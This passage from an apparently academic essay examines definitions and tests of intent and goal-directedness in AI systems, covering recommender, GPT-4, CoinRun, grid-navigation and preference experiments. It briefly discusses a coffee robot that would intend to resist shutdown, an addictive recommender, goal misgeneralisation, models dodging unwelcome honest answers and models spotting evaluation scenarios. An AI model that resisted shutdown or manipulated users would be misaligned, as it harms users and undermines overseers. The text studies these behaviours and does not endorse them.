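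Minimality can also exclude something that the agent plainly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student whose studying gets her good grades, which in turn get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and the effort of studying takes away 1, so studying is worth 19. If the grades were certain whether or not she studied, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. She would then stop studying, so she intends the grades. If only the job were certain, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. Making both certain would stop her, but that set is not minimal because making the grades certain is enough, so she does not intend the job.

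Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, separate from the grades that cause it. The job and the sense of accomplishment then form a minimal set of variables to hold fixed. Ward and colleagues' rule has the same structure and gives the same two answers. The result depends on how finely we describe the situation, and it seems odd that whether a student was aiming at a job should depend on whether we list her sense of accomplishment as a separate variable.

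### Intending an outcome in some settings only

Chance creates a further problem. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a spy in an enemy navy wants to lead submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy signals the direction of the mines, but sometimes the signal does not arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy had signalled.

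Ward and colleagues deal with this by fixing an outcome only in certain settings, and by requiring the set of settings to be minimal too. Fixing the submarine's course where the signal never arrived makes no difference, so minimality removes those settings. In their final informal version, an agent intends outcomes in a given setting with its action if:

1. those outcomes belong to a set of outcomes, and the setting belongs to a set of settings in which the action causes them;
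2. another action would be just as good if it were sure to cause the same outcomes in those settings; and
3. no smaller set of outcomes or settings would make the other action just as good.

The formal definition replaces actions with *policies*, which are rules giving the agent's output for each input. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting only if the reference set contains some alternative policy π̂ such that

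EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed, in the settings W, as under π)

where Y includes the outcome, the settings W for that outcome include the one in question, and both are minimal. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the listed outcomes turned out, in the listed settings, exactly as its actual policy would have made them turn out. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes were the agent's reason for preferring π to π̂. Different outcomes can have different sets of settings.

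This fixes both faults in the earlier definition. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision was an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world. The proof relies on minimality. If the outcome would be the same under the alternative policy in some setting, fixing it there would change nothing, so a minimal set leaves that setting out. The recommender therefore does not intend the viewing that happens because the user has fallen asleep, but it can intend ordinary viewing, because the definition no longer requires an intended outcome to be the best one.

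They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. Alice's car is not on such a path for Bob, since he neither gains nor loses anything from its destruction. Being on such a path is not enough, because an outcome can contribute to an agent's utility without being part of the reason for the agent's choice.

### The addictive recommender

The full version of the recommender example shows how much the result depends on the comparison. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Ward and colleagues note that the system has two best policies, matching the user's preference or always showing addictive content, since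 the user always watches under either one.

Suppose that it always shows addictive content. They conclude that it intentionally causes the user to watch, because any alternative would be just as good if the user were sure to watch regardless. They do not name a reference set in this example, and working through the inequality with different alternatives gives three different answers:

| Alternative policy | Its expected utility | Where watching must be fixed to bring this up to 1 | Where the system intends watching |
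|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the genre the user does not prefer | 0 | Both settings | Both settings |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | Where the user prefers drama | Where the user prefers drama |
| Match the user's preference | 1 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

If the alternative policy is "always show comedy", the system does not intend for users who prefer comedy to watch, because they would have watched anyway. If the alternative is the policy that matches preferences, the system intends nothing. The minimal set is empty because that policy is already just as good with no outcomes fixed. Ward and colleagues' conclusion holds in full only if the user would never watch under the alternative.

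The third answer follows because the definition explains a choice between two policies, and getting the user to watch is no reason to choose addictive content over content that the user likes. The answer still sounds wrong, since a system that shows addictive videos to keep people watching seems to intend them to watch. If the reference set includes several alternatives, it is also unclear whether the test must use the same one throughout. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best alternative in the set, so adding the preference-matching policy would remove the intention. Ward and colleagues require only that some alternative satisfy the inequality, and on one reading of the minimality condition the intention would remain.

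### Checking the definition against the law

Ashton proposes twelve desiderata for a definition of intent in algorithms, based mostly on criminal law. Ward and colleagues list seven of them and say their definition meets all but the one about side effects.

| Desideratum | Does the definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Yes, because the action must cause the result in the agent's own model |
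| The result need not be likely | Yes, any probability above zero is enough |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what is foreseeable and what causes what | Yes, if the model represents those beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes, with a qualification |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Yes, given suitable alternatives |
| An agent can obliquely intend a side effect | No, the definition covers only direct intent |
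| Intending a future result requires commitment to future action | Only in a thin sense |

The qualification about success comes from the definition's formal wording. An assassin who fires from a great distance and misses has not caused a hit, so he does not intentionally cause one in the actual setting. The definition applies to him only in settings where the bullet would have struck. To say that he fired intending to hit his target, we have to count what he would have caused in settings he thought possible. This extension is reasonable, and it agrees with Ward and colleagues' remark that the robotic surgeon intended to save the patient who died.

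Their example of means and ends is a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If the beans were already there, a plan that skipped getting them would be just as good, so the robot intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intends to resist being switched off, although nobody gave it that goal.

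For side effects, Ashton offers an extension. Once we know that an agent directly intends one outcome, it obliquely intends a separate outcome if

P(side effect | action and intended outcome) > C

where C is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the user of the definition chooses. He also counts side effects whose overall probability, given the action, is above C. Like the Law Commission's 1993 wording, the first condition covers a bomber whose device will probably fail. Even if the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the passengers are certain to die if the bomber gets the insurance money, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. The extension makes no use of the agent's utilities, which could make oblique intent easier to establish than direct intent. It also has a slightly comic result, as Ashton notices, since the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping.

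Ward and colleagues say their definition captures commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, which settles its future decisions. But a policy in this sense is just a rule from inputs to outputs, and following one is much less than having the settled plans Bratman describes.

### Intent without known beliefs or goals

To apply the inequality, we have to know what the agent believes and values. For most AI systems nobody knows either, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition that relies only on behaviour. It builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

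Ward and colleagues represent such a system by a *policy oracle*. This is a function that takes a change to the environment and returns the policy the system would follow after that change. For a person, it would say what Alice does about her plants as things are, what she does if they are sure to grow, what she does if the water is poisonous, and so on for every possible change. A system then has a *behavioural intention* to cause an outcome in a setting if:

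- the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes that the system's actual policy produces, and the setting belongs to the settings in which we fix them;
- the system would follow a different policy if those outcomes were fixed in those settings; and
- the sets of outcomes and settings are minimal.

The account identifies intent with this dependence between inputs and outputs. It no longer uses utilities or a reference set, and it replaces the judgement that some alternative would be just as good with an observable change in what the system does.

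Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition and the one based on beliefs and utilities agree under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also choose its actual policy over the alternative only when doing so brings strictly more utility.

Suppose that fixing an outcome makes the system switch from π to π̂. The policy π would have produced that outcome anyway, so fixing it leaves the value of π unchanged. Since the system is optimal and has switched, π̂ must now be at least as good as π, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, suppose that the inequality holds. If π̂ is now strictly better, an optimal system has to switch. If the two policies are equally good, an optimal system could stay with π, so the second assumption is needed to ensure that it switches.

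The second assumption rules out one of the recommender's comparisons, the one between addictive content and content that users prefer. Both are equally good for the system, so if preferred content is the alternative, a system that satisfied the assumption would never have shown addictive content.

Optimality after every possible change is a very strong requirement, but without it the behavioural definition is much more permissive. A faulty program that adopts an arbitrary new policy whenever anything around it changes would count as intending every outcome, because fixing any outcome would alter its behaviour. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. This brings back much of what Dennett's account required, because even though the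 test itself involves no interpretation, we call its result "intent" because the system behaves like a rational agent.

If that is a matter of degree, intent might be too. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes a numerical measure of agency and an "intention quotient" for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. He uses them to assess retrospectively whether an autonomous system that caused harm acted intentionally. A numerical measure suits systems that are only roughly rational, though a court would still have to decide how high a score must be to count as intent.

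Leaving out the agent's beliefs creates another problem. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. An observer whose model treats the pedestrian and the uncle as one person could easily conclude that he does. The behavioural definition therefore works only if the observer's model of the situation matches the agent's, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

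### Applying the definition to a language model

It is not obvious what would count as a change of policy in a language model. After training, the weights are fixed, so the model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. In one sense it has a single policy that never changes, and a new prompt is just another input. Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as a description of an environment and the model as a policy oracle that returns a way of responding in that environment, so changing the prompt corresponds to changing the environment. They concede that it is unclear how far terms such as "agent" and "policy" apply to language models.

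On this approach, an observer fixes an outcome by stating in the prompt that it will happen anyway. The test works only if the model takes this information into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a man who votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if the candidate loses. If the voter does not know about the army, the certainty of the result does not affect his vote, and he may still be voting to get the candidate elected. Similarly, a model that ignores the statement in its prompt, or treats it as false, may produce the same output as before while still aiming at the outcome.

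Random sampling adds another complication, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. In Ward and colleagues' formal definition, a policy gives exactly one output for each input, and any randomness comes from a private random seed that counts as part of the input. In practice, comparing two single replies is not enough. An observer should compare how often the model gives each kind of reply with and without the outcome fixed, and look for differences in substance, not just wording.

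The test for the user with chest pain compares a prompt that leaves open whether anyone has called for help with one that makes it clear that help is coming. If GPT-4 reliably urges the user to call in the first case and responds differently in the second, then on this account it was trying to get help to the user. That is not quite the same as trying to get the user to call. If a neighbour has already called an ambulance, the user no longer needs to call, but it isn't certain that they won't or will. To test for an intention about the call itself, the prompt would have to make the call certain, for instance by having the user say that they are already dialling.

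## What tests of goals and intent have found

Ward and colleagues tried the ambulance test on GPT-4. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 no longer urges them to call for help and instead answers the question about aspirin, telling them to chew a regular tablet unless they are allergic. Ward and colleagues count a model's policy as changed if its replies differ in meaning, as these do. They take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to cause the user to seek medical attention.

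This trial has no control. GPT-4 might also have changed its advice if the user had added a different sentence or sent the same message twice.

### The banana game and the explosive

Ward and colleagues' next trial does include a control. They instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once, and the user then asks what to have for breakfast.

| What the user says | GPT-4's reply | Ward and colleagues' conclusion |
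|---|---|---|
| Only asks the question | Hints at a long yellow fruit and invites the user to guess | GPT-4 is trying to get the user to say "banana" |
| Asks and suggests a banana | Agrees and drops the hints | GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" |
| Asks and suggests an apple | Approves, then hints at a yellow fruit that monkeys love | GPT-4 did not intend the user to say "apple" |

When the user mentioned an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting at bananas, which rules out the explanation that it stops hinting whenever the user names a food. Its words did change, however, so the result depends heavily on the observer's judgement that different hints at bananas count as the same policy.

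In a longer version, Ward and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and ask it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 writes that it has to get the user to say "monkey" first, and hints at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user says "monkey", it hints at "banana". Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also intended to get the user to say "monkey". This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because the instructions already gave the order of the steps.

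Ward and colleagues do not take the result of the last trial at face value. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and GPT-4 translates it into English. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Fixing the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4" changed GPT-4's policy, so a naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

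Ward and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the French text was about until the user named the explosive. GPT-4 would then be like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the definition would be wrong to ascribe an intention to it. In the second, GPT-4 understood the text all along, but naming C-4 changed the balance between two aims from its training, being helpful and being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user.

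Both readings predict a translation followed by a refusal, so these two replies cannot show which reading is right. A third prompt could name the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. Another refusal would show that the name was enough to cause it, but both readings predict that too. Asking GPT-4 beforehand what the text describes would help a little more, but a correct answer would show only that GPT-4 can identify the instructions when asked, not that it does so while translating.

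The refusal is also the wrong kind of change. Someone translating a recipe to teach it has no reason to continue after learning that the reader already knows it, but no reason to object either. The definition based on beliefs and utilities can take this difference into account, whereas the behavioural definition counts any change of policy.

All these results come from single exchanges with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. They illustrate how to apply the definition but do not measure how often the model behaves this way.

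### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. These agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level both run to the right.

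Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to separate the aim of getting it from the aim of reaching the end of the level. An agent trained on the standard game ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and kept running to the end. It did this even though the coin was guaranteed, so by the behavioural definition it had not been running in order to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, collected the coin wherever it was. This agent no longer travelled to the end when a coin was right in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

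CoinRun is a cleaner case than any of the GPT-4 trials because moving a coin changes the game itself, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt changes only what the model has read about the situation. The added sentence can also have other effects, as the C-4 trial showed. CoinRun also shows how an agent's aim can differ from what it was trained to do. The designers rewarded the first agent for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right.

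Even here, Ward and colleagues could not apply the whole definition, because they would have had to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which they say is infeasible. The first result therefore shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running to the end.

### How much a goal improves prediction

These trials have yes-or-no results, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They attribute a goal to a system to the degree that assuming it pursues that goal improves predictions of its behaviour.

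To make predictions from a goal, they have to allow for agents that pursue it badly. For every level of success that an agent could have, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Then they choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, and compare it with guessing at random. For a single decision *D* with *n* options, the score of a system that follows policy π is

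MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[log π′(*D* | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*)]

where π′ ranges over the policies derived from the goal, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For several decisions, the terms are added together. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, entropy being a measure of randomness.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese either to its left or to its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese also gives 80 percent to the correct side. Its average log probability is

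0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues accept these equal scores because they are measuring how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and they mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two cases.

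They tested the measure on simple agents in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agents' moves more random, the scores fell towards zero. Scores for the goal also fell when they enlarged it from one square to as many as four, even though the agents still played perfectly. More policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

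MEG tests whether attributing a goal to a system predicts its behavior better than random guessing does. Dennett's second premise requires that it also predict better than the design stance. MEG doesn't test this, so a thermostat that always switches the right way gets the highest possible score.

The score also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the only variables are the system's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, since some utility function will reward exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. To learn anything about GPT-4's reply, we would have to score it against something outside the text, such as whether users call an ambulance. We would also need real or simulated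 users to find out what happens under other policies.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this definition and attempts to find goals inside a system, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The problem about variables doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because once an observer has chosen the variables, the score is a fact about the system, and some choices are easier to defend than others.

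A more practical problem is that MEG covers only situations in which someone has observed the system. In standard CoinRun levels, the goal of reaching the end would predict the first agent's behaviour about as well as the goal of getting the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate an agent's true goals from others that happen to fit its behaviour, but leave this to future work.

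### Ability and effort

Scores like MEG tend to be low for an agent that tries hard but lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

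A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. In a made-up example, a model builds towers that average 17 cm, random choices would give 15 cm, and the model could have reached 18 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The hard part is estimating what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues did this by breaking tasks into parts and testing each part separately. Their tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10 percent of the block's height, so a careful model would average several measurements. The researchers tested how accurately a model can measure by giving it a separate task, working out the height of one block.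 They then ran 10,000 simulations using its errors from that task to calculate how high its towers would have been if it had measured as carefully in the main task.

In another task, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it must also build the towers, while some of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it. The fourth combines all these demands. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

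Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

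Long prompts do not seem to be the main explanation. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

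These results affect how well the behavioural definition suits language models, since it works best for systems that act optimally. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to a wide range of tasks. But adapting to many tasks doesn't guarantee near-optimal behaviour on a simple one. In Everitt and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, could build towers almost perfectly to a given plan, but it fell well short of optimal and did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan.

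A low score does not show that a model lacks the intention, since someone can intend to paint a room and still do it carelessly. The models may also have had competing aims from training, such as keeping replies short, which Everitt and colleagues did not measure. If a model aims for both tall towers and short replies, measuring each block only once could be its best policy.

### A key with nothing to unlock

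*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes something close to a repeated version of the ambulance test. In the study, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to find its way through grids of walls and open squares. It received each grid as text and chose one step at a time.

In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs. Removing the door guarantees the open path that the key was needed for, so the change in behaviour is evidence that the model had been fetching the key as a means.

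The remaining 17 percent are harder to interpret. When there was no door, 75 percent of the model's unnecessary moves went towards the key. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes, the model took the useless key in 67.3 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that the model wanted keys. The runs with and without the door suggest that the model has a strong tendency to fetch keys when it needs them to reach its goal, and a weaker tendency to move towards them when they serve no purpose.

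Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model was responding to incidental features of the layout. They rotated, reflected and transposed grids and swapped the start with the goal, none of which makes a grid harder. They found no statistically significant difference in performance. The model made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls.

A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing the goal but have misjudged where it is. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal states. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is suggestive at best, because overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly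 better than they fitted the reconstructed one.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a closer link between behaviour and internal states in models that write code. It identifies parts of the network that encode the next step of a program before the model starts writing that step, and finds that the same encoding can trigger the step in a different programming language.

### Do models have stable preferences?

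Goldstein and Levinstein worried that language models might behave too erratically to have desires. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers by having them choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Most earlier studies had only asked models what they preferred.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 5 or 10 items alphabetically. They picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, like sorting or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in models with greater general capability. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and all of them tended to avoid questions if the asker would not welcome an honest answer. Given a choice between the most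 and least popular types of question, a model would typically choose the most popular type 97 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues asked models to write whatever they wanted, then constructed questions that called for answers of that kind. Nearly all the models preferred these questions to every other type. The researchers call this preference "leisure"-seeking. A simpler, sceptical explanation is that a system that produces likely text will tend to pick the question whose answer resembles what it writes anyway.

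Fixing the outcome could help test what the models are aiming at. Suppose we told a model that it would have to sort the longer list whichever one it picked. If it had been choosing the shorter list to avoid tedious work, its preference should now disappear. If it still picked the shorter list, it would seem to be responding to the smaller number rather than the work.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that preferences were much less stable when they changed the task around the choice. They had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. Sometimes they asked only the question, and sometimes the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models' choices shifted significantly in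 37 percent of 300 comparisons between two contexts, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Rewording the question or changing the amount of randomness had far less effect.

They also had the models weigh outcomes against each other, such as lives in one region against lives in another. The order in which a model ranked the outcomes stayed roughly the same when the context changed, but the rates at which it traded one for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

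These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who report that contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A are less common in more capable models. A model can be consistent within every context and still have different preferences in each. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least. This may be partly because a good scriptwriter gives a video blogger opinions that suit the script. The model would then have one steady aim, to write well, and the preferences would belong to the character. This is a further reason to look for aims within a conversation before attributing them to the trained model.

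### A better ambulance test

An experimenter could repeat the heart attack trial more carefully, using three versions of the user's message. In the first, the user describes the symptoms and asks about aspirin. The second adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "My kitchen was painted last week", and the third instead adds that an ambulance is on its way. Comparing the first two versions would show how much replies change just because the message is longer.

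Each version of a test should be worded in several ways, because a result from a single wording might reflect only that wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured the same preferences with fifty prompts and found that some prompts could reverse a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards, and some models switched their answers when the two options appeared in reverse order.

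With ten wordings of each version and ten new conversations for each wording, the experimenter gets 100 replies per version. People then judge whether each reply urges the user to get emergency help, using a rule that the experimenter wrote down beforehand. They should not see the prompts, though some replies will mention the ambulance and give the version away. Suppose the results were as follows. These numbers are invented:

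| Version of the message | Replies urging emergency help, out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Symptoms and question only | 92 |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 89 |
| With an ambulance on its way | 31 |

The irrelevant sentence makes a difference of 3, which could easily be chance. The ambulance sentence makes a difference of 58 compared with the irrelevant one. If the replies are independent, the margin of error is about 11 either way, so the effect is real and large. The experimenter could conclude that the model's advice changed because of what the ambulance sentence says, rather than because of random sampling or the extra length. On the input-output account, this is good evidence that the model was urging the user to get help in order to bring help about.

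The experimenter should still break down the total of 31 by wording. If about three replies in ten urge emergency help under every wording, the model has a weakened tendency to do so. If the model always urges it under three wordings and almost never under the others, the average combines two different policies, and the experimenter would have to find out what the three wordings have in common.

The 31 replies also raise a problem for the definition, which covers whether the policy changed but not by how much. The model may have doubted that the ambulance was coming, or it may urge emergency help partly out of habit whenever someone mentions chest pain, much as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key it could not use. The experimenter can report the size of the effect, but we have to decide how large it must be before we say the model had the intention.

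The C-4 trial could use another control, because the word "ambulance" might affect the reply by itself. The user could say that an ambulance drove past the house this morning. If the model is responding to the prospect of help, it should go back to urging the user to call. To test the reverse, the user could say that a neighbour who is a paramedic is already driving them to hospital, which makes help certain without using the word "ambulance".

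The same design can test for side effects, as the apple did in the banana game. Urgent advice may frighten the user, so one version could have the user say they are already terrified. If the model urges them to call as often as before, it was not giving the advice in order to frighten them.

Even perfect results would not fully show whether the model aims for help to arrive, for the user to call or for the user to survive, because these outcomes usually go together in the prompts. Someone who regards the model as a producer of likely text would predict much the same results, because people who give medical advice also stop telling callers to get an ambulance once one is coming. A programmer could also write a short program that looks for signs of chest pain, checks whether the message says help is coming and chooses between two stored replies. If it recognised every wording, it would do better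 on this test than the model in the invented example.

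## What input-output accounts leave undecided

Two experimenters could run the ambulance test on the same model, get the same replies and still disagree about what the model intended. To apply an input-output account, they have to choose how to describe the outcomes, what to compare the reply with, which replies to treat as the same, how to make an outcome certain and how many situations to try. Critics complain that the accounts leave these choices open, which matters because each of the five can reverse the conclusion about what the model intended.

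### A call, a safe user or an approved answer

Suppose a model urges users with chest pain to call an ambulance, and stops once help is certain. It might be aiming to get the call made, to keep the user safe, or, because developers trained it on human ratings, to give an answer that raters would approve of.

Whether the model intends the call depends on which description is right. If it is aiming at the user's safety, it intends the call as a means. If it is aiming at an approved answer, it does not intend the call on Ward and colleagues' definition, which is based on beliefs and utilities. Raters judge the text and never learn what the user did, so the call makes no difference to anything the model values. The behavioural test gives a positive result in both cases, because raters would prefer a different answer once the message mentions an ambulance.

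The best reply is to test unusual cases in which these aims would lead to different answers. For example, a user with chest pain might live in a remote village where an ambulance takes two hours but a neighbour could drive them to hospital in ten minutes. A model that aims to get users to call an ambulance would still urge them to call, while a model that aims to keep users safe would send them to the neighbour. If raters had followed a rule that every answer about chest pain must begin with the emergency number, a model that aims for their approval would still begin with the number.

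### The alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and the belief-based definition of Ward and colleagues both compare the chosen action with a reference set of alternatives. Suppose a model aims at the user's survival and urges them to call an ambulance. If the alternative is a reply that only discusses aspirin, the model intends the user to reach hospital. If the alternative is to have a neighbour drive the user there, they reach hospital either way and the ambulance adds only treatment during the journey, so the model intends the treatment but not the user's arrival at hospital. The recommender's intention similarly disappeared when the alternative was content that people liked.

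These verdicts do not conflict, because one explains why the model urged a call rather than discussing aspirin, and the other why it preferred an ambulance to a neighbour. People's reasons also vary with the comparison. A verdict of this kind is therefore incomplete until someone states the alternative. The behavioural definition avoids this problem because it has no reference set, and the alternative is whatever the system switches to.

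### What counts as a change

Taken strictly, the behavioural definition counts any difference in policy as a change, and almost any added sentence slightly shifts the probabilities a language model computes for each token. On this reading, a model told that a kitchen has just been painted would intend the kitchen to be painted, provided its replies could affect whether it was painted. Ward and colleagues avoid this result by counting only differences in meaning.

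Experimenters who compare replies by meaning can still disagree about whether the model has an intention. Suppose that, with an ambulance on its way, the model tells the user to stay on the phone with the emergency operator. An experimenter who records whether each reply recommends contact with the emergency services will find no change, but one who records whether it tells the user to place a call will find a change and conclude that the model has an intention.

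A better rule would group replies by their effect on the outcome under test. Two replies would count as the same if they made a call equally likely, even if their wording differed. An experimenter would have to estimate those effects, for instance with simulated users, but would no longer have to decide which differences in meaning matter.

Because a model's replies are sampled randomly, an input-output account also needs a rule for how large a change in them counts. Suppose fixing an outcome lowers the share of urgent replies from 92 to 90 percent. With 100 replies per version, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the drop could not be told apart from chance. With 10,000 replies per version, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the same drop would be clear. Collecting more replies cannot give the model an intention, so the size of the drop has to matter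 as well as whether it can be detected.

### Making an outcome certain

A sentence that makes an outcome certain also carries other information. "An ambulance is already on its way" suggests that somebody has called the emergency services and that the user has already followed the usual advice. A model that doesn't intend to get help to the user might still change its reply to avoid repeating that advice, which would look like evidence of intent. A model that does have this intention might leave its reply unchanged because it doesn't treat the sentence as true.

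Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system knows about when it settles on a policy from changes that someone makes afterwards without its knowledge. Fixing an outcome tests for intent only if the system is aware of the change. An experimenter can teach a mouse that the cheese has moved by repeating the trial. With a language model, the experimenter can often convey the change only through the prompt.

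Models do not accept everything in a prompt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked several Google models whether, in real use, they were likely to meet prompts like the invented scenarios in MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie. All the models except Gemma judged most groups of scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess who had written each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher for the MASK scenarios but rarely for the real prompts.

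Other prompts seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So a small difference in wording may determine whether a model treats an ambulance as real or as part of a story.

Experimenters can reduce this risk by changing the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed, as Arghal and colleagues did when they removed the locked door. In a conversation, they can give the assurance in several ways that carry different side information, and ask questions whose answers depend on whether help is coming. These questions are an imperfect check because a model that is playing along with a story will answer to fit it.

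### How widely and how strongly

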